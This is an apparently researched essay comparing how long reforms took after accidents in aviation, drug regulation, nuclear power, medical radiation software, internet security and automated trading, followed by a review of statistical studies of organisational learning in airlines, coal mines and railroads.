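On 30 June 1956 two airliners, one from TWA and one from United, collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both had left the airways that controllers supervised, so the pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. A controller in Salt Lake City knew that both aircraft were at 21,000 feet and would cross the same line at about the same time, but his duties did not include warning them.

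The danger was already known. In 1948 a committee of civil and military experts had proposed a common traffic control system using radar. In November 1949 a fighter plane struck an airliner near Washington, killing all 55 people on the airliner. Late in 1955 an advisory group told the government that it urgently needed to improve air traffic control. President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis, a Kodak executive, to plan the work in February 1956, four months before the Grand Canyon collision.

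Congress then voted more money for radar and controllers. In August 1957, on Curtis's advice, it created a temporary Airways Modernization Board. Curtis also recommended a permanent independent agency, but setting one up might have taken years. In April and May 1958, military jets hit two more airliners. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for the new agency the day after the second collision, and Eisenhower signed it in August. The Federal Aviation Agency could set rules for civil and military aircraft in the same airspace. Over the following years, it expanded the areas where every pilot needed a controller's clearance to fly.

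The Grand Canyon collision therefore came after the planning had begun. It probably sped up the funding, while the collisions of 1958 sped up the creation of the agency.

The reform did not end collisions immediately. In December 1960 two airliners under air traffic control collided over New York, killing 134 people, including six on the ground. One had flown past the point where it should have circled. The agency responded with a speed limit for aircraft near airports. Airline accident rates fell over the following decades, but navigation equipment, engines and training also improved during that time.

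### Two drug disasters and two laws

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and no law required it to. A few inexpensive animal tests would have prevented the deaths, and published research had already linked the solvent to kidney damage.

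The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only on the technicality that its label was false, because "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none.

Congress had been debating a new drug law since 1933, and the Senate had passed a version earlier in 1937. But the main bills did not require a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Legislators added that requirement after the deaths, and President Roosevelt signed the act in June 1938. This case is stronger evidence of causation than anything in the steamboat record, because the disaster changed the law's content as well as its timing.

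Thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children around the world. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Under the 1938 act the company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence of safety inadequate and asked about reports that the drug damaged patients' nerves. She was still not satisfied in November 1961, when the German maker withdrew the drug.

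The United States had fewer than 20 known cases of thalidomide birth defects, even though American doctors had given out samples as part of supposed trials. West Germany, which had no comparable requirement for proof of safety, had thousands. The American requirement, which became law after an earlier drug disaster, had largely protected the country. Kelsey's stubbornness also helped, since a less demanding reviewer might have let the 60-day review period run out.

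Whether the harm was preventable is harder to judge for thalidomide than for the elixir. The warnings published in 1960 were about nerve damage, not birth defects, so they fail a strict test that requires a warning to name the mechanism of the later harm. But some companies already tested drugs on pregnant animals, and thalidomide's maker could have done so too.

The second American law grew out of hearings on drug prices that Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959. By mid-1962 his colleagues had weakened his bill. In July the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story. Congress then strengthened the bill and passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October. The law ended automatic approval and required patients' consent in most drug trials. It also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, which would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it was an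 effective sedative. That proposal came from Kefauver's investigation, but Congress passed it because of the thalidomide scandal. This is very close to what Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts.

### Three Mile Island and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear power had binding safety rules long before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. The accident mainly changed how utilities ran their plants and learned from one another. It released little radiation and killed nobody directly, but it ruined a new reactor, and the cleanup cost about a billion dollars.

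The similar valve failure in Ohio happened at the Davis-Besse plant on 24 September 1977, when the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. After about 20 minutes, the operators worked out what had happened and closed a second valve. At Three Mile Island the reactor was near full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the equivalent valve. The engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had proposed a warning to other plants, but it stalled when another department raised a technical question that nobody answered.

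The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) lists Three Mile Island among accidents with missed signals, but cautions that hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were. It also describes a dilemma in setting the threshold for reporting precursors, the events that lead up to accidents. Dangerous events go unreported if the threshold is too high, but false alarms can overwhelm the system if it is too low. Perrow complained of the second problem in the thousands of reports that nuclear plants filed.

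Regulators had other warnings. A federal study in 1975 had concluded that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe breaks that had dominated safety reviews. In September 1978 an expert group advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make better use of records from operating plants. That advice led to the commission's programme for analysing accident precursors, which began in 1979, although people often count it among the responses to Three Mile Island.

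The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. It sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant, and circulates lessons from equipment failures and mistakes. It cannot order a plant to close. Its influence comes from confidential ratings shown to the heads of the utilities, and from an insurer that takes its assessments into account. Every utility also knew that a second accident anywhere could destroy the industry. The regulator required better training and instruments, and in August 1980 it issued new rules on emergency planning.

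Of these cases, INPO is the best candidate for a reform caused by an accident, because the industry does not seem to have had a plan for anything like it in early 1979. Meltdowns are too rare to show directly whether INPO made them less likely. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much less common during the 1980s, which is encouraging, but they are only a proxy for serious harm.

### How long the lags were

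The lag depends heavily on which accident it is measured from. The table gives it twice, once from an early serious incident and once from the accident that people usually cite. The early incident for medicines was in 1901, when a contaminated diphtheria treatment killed 13 children in St Louis. Congress began licensing the makers of vaccines and similar products the next year, but it did not require proof of safety for other new drugs until 1938. The early incident for nuclear power was in January 1961, when an explosion at an Army test reactor in Idaho killed its three operators.

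| Entry (United States) | Steamboat boilers | Factory boilers | Air traffic control | New drugs | Nuclear operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published warning | About 1800 | 1817, in Britain | 1948 | Before 1937 | 1975 |
| First serious incident | June 1816 | 1850 or earlier | 1949 or earlier | 1901 or earlier | January 1961 |
| New institution | 1852 | 1866, an insurer | 1957 | 1906, forerunner of the FDA | December 1979 |
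| Binding, enforced rule | August 1852 | 1907, in one state | August 1958 | June 1938 | August 1980 |
| Measured fall in harm | Before 1850 | No reliable date | No reliable date | No continuous series | 1980s, by proxy |
| **Lag from first serious incident** | 36 years | At least 57 years | At least 8 years 9 months | At least 36 years | 19 years 7 months |
| Best-known accident | Moselle, 1838 | Brockton, 1905 | Grand Canyon, 1956 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
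| **Lag from best-known accident** | 14 years | 2 years | 2 years 2 months | 8 months | 1 year 5 months |

The last row is misleading because it makes societies seem to learn quickly from accidents. People remember Brockton partly because a law followed it, while the Hague Street explosion killed slightly more people and is largely forgotten. Choosing accidents for their fame therefore tends to select those that preceded reforms, and will show short lags whether or not accidents usually change anything. A fairer study would start from a list of every serious accident and count how many led to a new rule within, say, three years. For steamboats, which had 233 explosions and one weak law by 1848, the result would depend on whether that law counted as a success for each explosion in the three years before it, even though most of those explosions had no separate influence on it.

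Searching for earlier drafts also has limits, because a draft shows that somebody had thought of a reform but not that it would have passed. Congress had left a drug bill unfinished for four years before the elixir killed anyone, and South Carolina's legislature rejected or ignored 19 boiler bills. In such cases a proposal may become law only because of an accident, and nobody can tell from the files how much longer it would have taken otherwise.

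## Case histories from computing

After computing's best-known accidents, people organised quickly, but some of the underlying faults lasted for decades. Computing might have been expected to mature faster than the steamboat trade, because a corrected program can be copied at almost no cost, whereas every steamboat needed its own new pump.

### Six overdoses with the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven of them, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Three died of complications, including one who already had terminal cancer. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced the story together from lawsuits and regulators' files. (This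 is Clark Turner, not the sociologist Barry Turner.)

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter then evened out the rays and absorbed many of them. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The main danger was a full-strength beam with no target or filter in its path.

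An earlier model, the Therac-20, had *interlocks*, separate circuits and mechanical locks that kept the beam off unless the equipment was set correctly, whatever the computer did. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. A single programmer had written the software over several years, partly by reusing code from older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. AECL estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, but gave no reason for the number.

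The first overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The patient told the technician, "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was not possible. The clinic's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal treatment is about 200. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it out, and three days later AECL's engineers told him that it could not.

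In July a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, kept stopping during a treatment and displaying "no dose". The operator pressed a key to continue each time, as was normal procedure, until the fifth stop locked the machine. Therac-25s stopped so often, about 40 times on some days at one clinic, that operators no longer worried about it. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, improved that part of the design and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. In its report to the FDA, AECL admitted that it could only suspect the cause.

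AECL's claim after one accident made the next one harder to recognise. In December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip, and the staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that because AECL had just made the machine so much safer, they did not believe she had received an overdose. AECL sent them two pages of reasons why an overdose was impossible and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

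The fault was discovered only after two fatal overdoses at the same clinic in Tyler, Texas. After the first, in March 1986, AECL again said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and suggested that the clinic had an electrical problem. An independent engineering firm found none, and the clinic went back to using the machine. Four days later the machine overdosed a second patient, whom the same operator heard moaning for help.

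The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to repeat what she had done. Both times she had typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software stopped checking for corrections early in that period. Years of practice had made her fast enough to finish within the eight seconds, and when she did, the screen showed an electron treatment but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

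### Whether AECL could have prevented them

The Therac-20 comes close to a controlled experiment, because it had the same bug as the Therac-25 but kept its hardware interlocks. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week after a new class arrived and then not at all for months. After hearing about the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, Texas, the physicist Frank Borger traced the failures to the unusual ways students corrected their typing. The bug was only a nuisance there, because the interlocks kept the beam off. So a remedy was already in use before the first overdose, and AECL had chosen to leave it out of the Therac-25.

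A warning is harder to find. AECL had dealt with a "cursor up" problem at the Marietta clinic early in 1985, but nobody knows whether it was related to the Tyler bug. No one seems to have published a warning about this machine before June of that year. The first overdose therefore doesn't qualify as preventable by the strict test, although leaving out standard interlocks was poor engineering even then.

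By January 1986, before the later overdoses, a consultant, the Canadian radiation regulator and the Hamilton clinic's lawyer had all called for a device to check the turntable independently of the computer. AECL did not fit one. A year later, at Yakima, the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. The software skipped the position check whenever a counter read zero, which happened each time the counter passed 255, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment. An independent check would very probably have kept the beam off. It might not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable seems to have followed the operator's correction and only the beam settings were wrong.

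### What regulators changed, and what lasted

The Canadian regulator had also asked AECL, in November 1985, to make the machine shut down fully after a dose fault, so that operators could not resume with a single key. AECL only cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. Gordon Symonds, who wrote the analysis behind the request, said that the regulator would have forced AECL to comply if the later accidents had not changed everyone's priorities. If he was right, part of the reform was on its way before anyone died in Tyler, although the regulator was already reacting to the injury in Hamilton.

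American regulators knew less because manufacturers had to report serious injuries to the FDA but hospitals did not. A government study found that the agency heard of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. It learned what had happened in Tyler from the Texas health department. On 2 May 1986 the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective, though clinics could keep using it. AECL had sent them a letter telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts, but the letter did not mention the danger, so the FDA made AECL write to them again.

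AECL's plan for permanent repairs then went through five revisions. The FDA's reviewers kept asking for basics such as a written test plan. In the last set of test results, the fix appeared not to work because a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. The Yakima patient received his overdose during this process. AECL's quality manager said that changes planned after the Tyler accidents, but not yet installed, would have prevented it.

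In February 1987 regulators in both countries had AECL tell clinics to stop routine treatment. The final plan, in July, included an interlock on the turntable and a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner credit the users with much of this. Hospital physicists had formed a group in 1986, shared what they knew and drawn up their own list of repairs. Some had already added interlocks to their machines, including an interlock in Vancouver that AECL called redundant.

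Broader rules took longer. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report serious incidents with medical devices. The FDA's design-control rules, which took effect in June 1997, require manufacturers to validate a device's software and analyse its risks. The main international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, appeared in 2006, 21 years after the Marietta overdose. Manufacturers following it grade each piece of software by the harm its failure could do, then document, test and maintain it accordingly. The Therac-25's program had sparse documentation and no test plan, so it could not have met the standard. Compliance is voluntary in the United States, but the FDA recognises the standard, so following it makes approval easier.

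It is uncertain how much of this the Therac-25 accidents caused. Engineering students still learn about them, and the reporting law addressed a gap they had exposed. But by 2006 software ran so many medical devices that someone would probably have written a standard anyway.

It is also uncertain whether patients became safer. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reviewed each cause of the accidents and found most still common. Engineers were still replacing hardware safeguards with software and assuming that code that had been safe in one machine would be safe in another. Overdoses in radiation therapy had continued, some because operators could not see or react to error messages, and hospitals then blamed the operators. She judged the FDA's initial response to the Therac-25 impressive but its follow-through weak.

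Leveson also thinks that most standards check the wrong thing. They check that a program does what its specification says, while nearly all accidents involving software come from a specification that was wrong or incomplete. The Therac-25 was unusual in that its accidents involved coding errors. If she is right, a manufacturer could follow every step of such a standard and still build a dangerous machine.

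But she gives no accident rates, so the risk to each patient may have risen or fallen. Her one success story comes from outside medicine. The US Navy lost a submarine every three years on average until the Thresher sank in 1963. It then created the SUBSAFE safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and rules out estimated probabilities. Over the next 54 years, the navy lost no submarine that the programme covered. It had an advantage over the FDA because it owned the whole fleet and could keep a boat in port.

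### The Morris worm and the first emergency team

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a *worm*, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, apparently to measure the size of the internet. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris feared that administrators would fake the answer, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. This was so often that copies piled up until the machines could do nothing else. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the usual estimate that the worm reached 6,000 machines, about 10% of the network. The foundation wants society to welcome AI agent incidents as useful in the way this one was.

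The worm broke into computers by guessing passwords, using links between machines that accepted connections from each other without a password, and abusing a debugging feature in a mail program. It also sent 536 characters to a service that had set aside room for 512. The service did not check the length, so the extra characters overwrote neighbouring memory and made the computer run the worm's instructions. This is a *memory-safety* flaw, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not.

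Specialists had known about such flaws for years. A study for the US Air Force described this kind of attack in 1972. In 1980 the computer scientist Tony Hoare complained in his Turing Award lecture that programming languages still let people switch off or omit the automatic checks that catch these errors. In the 1960s, his own customers had asked to keep the checks. The checks slowed programs down, which mattered on the computers of the day, but a programmer could have fixed the flaw in the service that Morris attacked by changing about one line.

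There had been a warning that named the mechanism, and at least in this service there was an easy remedy. But people had not foreseen that an attack would exploit known weaknesses on so many computers at once. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Eugene Spafford, who wrote that the attack "came as a great surprise to almost everyone".

Serious incidents had occurred before the worm. In 1983 the FBI caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Congress passed a computer crime law in 1984 and a stronger one in 1986, and Morris became the first person a jury convicted under the 1986 law. These laws applied to intruders and placed no requirements on companies that sold software with security holes.

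Over two days, university researchers stopped the worm by telephoning people they knew. They sometimes wondered whether a patch they had been sent was really another virus. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which sponsored the internet, then asked a research institute at Carnegie Mellon University to set up a permanent contact point, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). The Defense Department announced CERT on 6 December, less than five weeks after the worm, and the team received its first call that night. By the end of the week, CERT had four people working part-time under what its first manager called a handshake agreement. Some of the early staff had no background in security.

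The causal link is about as clear here as it is for the nuclear operators' institute that followed Three Mile Island. No such team existed before the worm, and the new one was designed for the problem the worm had exposed. William Scherlis recalled in Communications of the ACM that, when the team was being planned, its founders wanted a safe place for institutions to share information they might not make public. They also expected the team to be the first of many.

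### Fifteen years to build trust

In 1989 another worm spread among computers on a different network. Scientists at several sites analysed it separately, and small mistakes in their analyses kept them from seeing that they were all studying the same program. In 1990 CERT and ten other teams formed an association, later called FIRST, to exchange information. Nine of the eleven founders were US government agencies.

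Slayton and Clarke argue that the hard problem from then on was trust. A team that learns of an unpatched flaw can tell another team only if it trusts that team to keep the flaw secret and act on it. Early members knew one another and would vouch for newcomers, but that stopped working as the internet grew and companies began selling incident response. In 1998 the teams published standards of conduct on matters such as secure communication and which kinds of incident each team would handle, but a team could agree to a standard without following it.

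When the Melissa virus struck in March 1999, FIRST needed almost four days to collect reports from its members and summarise what was happening around the world. One person involved recalled that most of the global map was blank. A pilot coordination centre for Europe closed later that year, partly because national teams saw it as competition.

In 2000 European teams started a service that checked a team's practices before accrediting it. By 2006 it had accredited 48 teams and listed 44 more. Training courses began in 2002, with a social evening added because participants wanted to get to know each other. Teams in Asia and the Pacific formed their own association in 2003 and soon ran joint drills. The attempt to automate the exchange of reports went less well. The shared format had so many options that one user joked about how much it could define.

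By about 2005, more than fifteen years after the worm, the system had settled into a patchwork of regional groups. This was progress, though Slayton and Clarke do not try to measure how much harm it prevented.

### The flaw that stayed

CERT and its successors dealt with attacks after they had started and helped vendors patch individual holes, but they did not make programmers write safer code. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer used the same general kind of flaw as Morris's to infect about 75,000 computers, most within ten minutes. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. In 2019 Microsoft reported that memory-safety flaws still made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year.

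Where memory errors have declined, they have done so recently. In November 2025 Google reported that they made up less than 20% of the vulnerabilities in Android, its phone operating system, down from 76% in 2019. The number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not shrink merely because other kinds of flaw became more common. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in languages that prevent most memory errors automatically, such as Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015. Better tools probably contributed more to the decline than any single attack did. The problem persists elsewhere. In 2025 MITRE, which catalogues software flaws, ranked three kinds of memory error among the ten most dangerous software weaknesses.

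Slayton and Clarke offer two reasons for the delay. The first is Collingridge's dilemma. The early internet's designers had assumed a small community whose members trusted one another, and by 1988 so many machines depended on the resulting design that it was difficult to change. The second is that buyers cannot easily tell a secure program from an insecure one, so a company that spends heavily on security may earn nothing for it.

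They also believe that even well-designed systems are too complex to be free of errors, and that someone will always have to find and patch them. That is surely true of software in general, and it makes emergency teams worth having however good the code becomes. It is a less convincing excuse for memory-safety flaws, which Android's programmers have now largely stopped adding.

### Knight Capital and the rule it broke

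On the morning of 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, placed unintended orders for about 45 minutes. According to Courthouse News, which quotes the regulator's order, Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Closing these positions cost the firm more than $460 million and nearly bankrupted it.

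Knight had been preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician copied new code to only seven of Knight's eight servers, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched on the old function, which kept sending out orders after the customer's request had been filled. While staff searched for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function on those as well.

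The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that an internal system at Knight had sent a group of employees 97 automated emails before the market opened, identifying an error in the router, the program that sends out orders. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, although people often say that it ignored 97 alerts. Staff could have used the emails to fix the problem, but no one was assigned to act on them. The Therac-25's operators had a similar difficulty, since their screens showed error messages throughout the day that rarely indicated how serious the problem was.

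Knight Capital's accident was preventable by any reasonable definition. A second person could have checked the servers in minutes, and Knight could have set a limit that stopped trading once its positions grew too large. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010 and in effect from 2011, already required brokers to have controls against erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that exceeded preset limits, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight agreed to pay $12 million for breaking the rule, less than 3% of what the accident had already cost.

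The SEC proposed this rule in January 2010, four months before the "flash crash", in which share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and adopted it six months after the crash. Unusually, regulators had written down the right precaution before the accident it should have prevented, the one at Knight. But mature practice also needs enforcement and independent checks. The SEC did not bring its first case under the rule, against Knight, until October 2013, so a broker could have weak controls for two years without facing enforcement.

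The SEC adopted a further rule, Regulation SCI, in November 2014, and firms had to comply a year later. It requires stock exchanges, clearing houses and large trading venues to test their systems, review them every year and report serious failures. It replaced voluntary guidelines that the SEC had issued in 1989 after the stock market crash of October 1987, which an official inquiry had blamed partly on computerised selling strategies. Knight's failure was among several that strengthened the case for binding rules, but Regulation SCI would not have covered the router that failed, because the rule does not apply to brokers as such. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

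Similar errors have continued. In August 2013 Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mistaken options orders and lost $38 million, and the SEC later fined it under the market access rule. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked more than half of the order and probably averted a much larger loss. But the trader dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible, and sold $1.4 billion of shares before cancelling the rest. Two incidents are too few to show a trend.

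### Organisations come sooner than remedies

For the internet, the table counts rules that bind software makers, not those that bind intruders.

| Entry | Medical radiation software | Internet software | Automated share trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published warning | None found that named the fault | 1972 | January 2010 or earlier |
| First serious incident | June 1985 | 1983 or earlier | October 1987 |
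| New institution | 1986, users' group | December 1988, CERT | 1989, voluntary SEC reviews |
| Binding rule | June 1997 | No general US rule | July 2011 |
| Measured fall in harm | No reliable date | 2019–2025, by proxy, for Android | No reliable date |
| **Lag from first serious incident** | 12 years | At least 43 years, still open | 23 years 9 months |
| Best-known accident | Therac-25, 1985–87 | Morris worm, 1988 | Knight Capital, 2012 |
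| **Lag from best-known accident** | 12 years | At least 38 years, still open | Rule came a year earlier |

The European Union has gone further than the United States in regulating internet software. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for most products with digital elements. The main requirements apply from December 2027.

In each column, people created an organisation or a programme of reviews within about six years of the first serious incident, and many years before any binding rule. Organisations and reviews came first because they were easier to set up. CERT needed a budget, a telephone and four part-time workers, and no software company had to change anything, whereas removing memory-safety flaws meant persuading thousands of companies to rewrite programs that already sold well.

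The Therac-25 shows why a fault in one product can be fixed sooner than a widespread engineering habit. AECL was the only manufacturer, it had eleven machines to repair, and regulators could tell clinics to stop using them. Despite its delays, AECL produced a final repair plan about two years after the first overdose. The habit of trusting software with a job that hardware used to do wasn't limited to one company. No regulator could order a recall to fix it, and Leveson was still finding it three decades later.

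## Statistical studies of learning after accidents

Government accident records cover hundreds of airlines and thousands of mines, so they are less skewed towards famous disasters than case histories are. Most published estimates suggest that organisations learn from accidents. But a chance improvement can look like learning, and several of the studies use the same type of statistical model, which can show learning even in random numbers.

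### Separating accidents from other experience

The studies grew out of research on the *learning curve*, the tendency of factories' unit costs to fall by roughly the same percentage each time their total output doubles. Airline accident rates have fallen in a similar way. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces figures showing that American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86. The decline alone cannot show whether the airline learned from its accidents, from its uneventful flights or from its competitors, or simply bought better aircraft.

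To separate these explanations, researchers fit a model of roughly this form:

accident rate = *a* × own past accidents + *b* × other organisations' past accidents + *c* × operating experience + *d* × time + other factors

If *a* is negative, organisations with more past accidents have lower accident rates than otherwise similar organisations. The time term accounts for changes that affect all organisations, such as new technology. The other factors usually include size, since a large airline flies more than a small one and so has more accidents.

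The model represents forgetting by giving older accidents less weight. Haunschild and Sullivan counted an airline's events from the previous year in full, those from the year before at two-thirds and those from the year before that at one-third, and ignored anything older. This version fitted their data better than versions in which old events kept their full weight. If *a* were −0.6, one accident would lower the expected rate by 0.6 in the first year, 0.4 in the second and 0.2 in the third. In the fourth year the rate would return to its original level, unless something else had changed.

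### How luck can look like learning

Suppose that 100 factories each average two incidents a year, and that the incidents happen independently and at random. The yearly count at each factory then follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a 5.3% chance of five or more incidents. In a given year, about five of the 100 factories will have that many, and they will average 5.4.

Those factories are no more dangerous than the rest, so they will average two incidents the next year. Their incidents will have fallen by 63% through regression to the mean, although nobody has learned anything. If their managers held a safety campaign after the bad year, they would probably credit it for the drop. The 13 or 14 factories with no incidents in the first year will also average two in the second, and that rise will look like complacency.

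Only a fall below two incidents per factory would be evidence of learning. But without any learning, five factories would average about ten incidents in total, so seven or eight could easily be luck.

Real factories differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose half of them average one incident a year and the other half average three. About nine in 100 will have five or more incidents in a given year, and nearly all of those will be from the dangerous half. They will average 5.7 incidents that year and 3.0 the next, a fall of almost half, but still more than the average factory has. A researcher could use the same records to argue that incidents make factories safer or that they predict more incidents.

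Comparing each factory with its own long-run average accounts for these lasting differences but can create a new error. If a factory has 5, 1, 2, 1 and 1 incidents over five years, it averages 2 a year. The last four years average 1.25 and look unusually safe only because the bad first year raised the overall average.

### Airlines learned more from varied accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan used federal records of accidents and less serious incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Their main sample has 1,781 observations, each covering one airline in one year. They used a random-effects regression, which draws on differences between airlines as well as changes within each airline over time.

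The airlines averaged 4.07 events per 100,000 departures. Each additional event in the previous year predicted 0.041 fewer, a reduction of about 1%. The standard error was 0.020, so the result was barely statistically significant. It was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for how varied the causes of an airline's recent events had been.

The variety of causes mattered more. The researchers sorted causes into 23 categories and calculated how evenly each airline's events were spread across them. An airline with variety one standard deviation above average had about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures.

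An airline executive gave the researchers a possible explanation. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew left the covers off two engines, which lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline realised that the pilot and the mechanics had all been rushing to get a flight out on time. If both accidents had involved de-icing, the airline might simply have blamed the pilots.

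The largest airlines with mixed fleets did not show this benefit. Their accident rates fell as the whole industry flew more miles, possibly because they learned from other airlines or because technology improved generally.

Airlines did not seem to learn more from more severe events. Those whose recent events had been more severe went on to have more events, about 2.2 more per 100,000 departures for each point on a four-point severity scale. This is some evidence against the idea that a terrible accident makes people focus on safety, although some airlines may have been more dangerous throughout the period. Among airlines with the least varied fleets, more severe events were followed by fewer later events.

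Haunschild and Sullivan found that accidents with a single cause reduced later accidents with the same cause, but accidents with several causes had no such effect. They argue that regression to the mean does not explain this difference, because luck would have affected both kinds. That is a fair defence, but the result also means that airlines learned the narrowest lesson most reliably, much as the sociologist Barry Turner would have expected.

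### Coal mines improved and then forgot

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) reports a much larger effect from fatal accidents in American coal mines between 1983 and 2006. The sample included 938 fatal accidents and 20,864 mines, according to BYU, where Peter Madsen taught. After a fatal accident, the likelihood of another at the same mine was about 85% lower for two years. The benefit then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the likelihood of a fatal one by 7%, but only for a year.

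Madsen suspected that mines lose the lessons of an accident because workers leave. Annual turnover in the industry was 37%. If every worker were equally likely to leave, about 40% of those present at an accident would still be there after two years and 10% after five. This is consistent with how long the improvement lasted, but his data could not show why mines improved or why the improvement ended.

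The 85% figure probably rests on few events. A typical mine had a fatal accident about once in 250 years. If the mines that had the 938 accidents were typical, about seven or eight would have had a second accident within two years by chance, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Large mines have more accidents, so the true numbers were probably higher, but a few more accidents could still have changed the estimate considerably. A mine may also cut production or close after a death, which would reduce later fatal accidents because fewer miners would be at work.

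*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict Madsen. The study followed 27,466 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and used each year's injuries and near misses to predict whether a mine would have a fatal accident the next year. A fatal accident was 37% more likely for each permanently disabling injury, after adjustment for hours worked. It was 2% more likely for each near miss, usually a roof fall that hurt nobody.

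Both studies could be right, as the earlier example of the factories suggests. Dangerous mines have more injuries and deaths every year, even if each becomes a little more careful after an accident. Minor accidents may therefore be more useful for identifying dangerous mines than for making them safer. Mine size also matters a great deal. Without the adjustment for hours worked, each disabling injury appeared to make a fatal accident more than six times as likely.

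### Mines near someone else's disaster

Regression to the mean is much less of a problem when researchers study organisations that did not have the accident themselves. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* measures what happened at other mines in the same state after a disaster, which it defines as an accident with at least five deaths. These mines had not been having an unusually bad year, so there was no reason to expect their accident rates to fall back to normal.

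In the second year after a disaster, accident rates at these mines were between 18% and 80% lower. Productivity was 11% lower, and there was some evidence that the mines had more managers. Using published estimates of the value of a life and the cost of injuries, the study concludes that the lost productivity was worth about two and a half times as much as the extra safety. Mine owners who made a similar calculation would have had a strong reason to return to their old practices once the pressure eased.

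This study is better evidence than Madsen's that an accident can improve safety, but it also shows limits to how far the improvement spreads. An earlier version, *Fatalities and Disasters in Coal Mining* (2014), found no significant effect on mines nationwide. Madsen found a small effect, with a fatal accident reducing the likelihood of another at any American mine by 2.5% to 3%. Operators of every mine in the country could have read the accident report, so the technical lessons cannot explain why neighbouring mines responded so much more. Pressure from state officials or the local public is a more likely explanation.

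Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, modelled the cost of accidents per mile at the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They found that a railroad learned mainly from its own experience when its accident rate was close to the level it aspired to. When the rate moved away from that level, the railroad learned less from its own accidents and more from those of other railroads.

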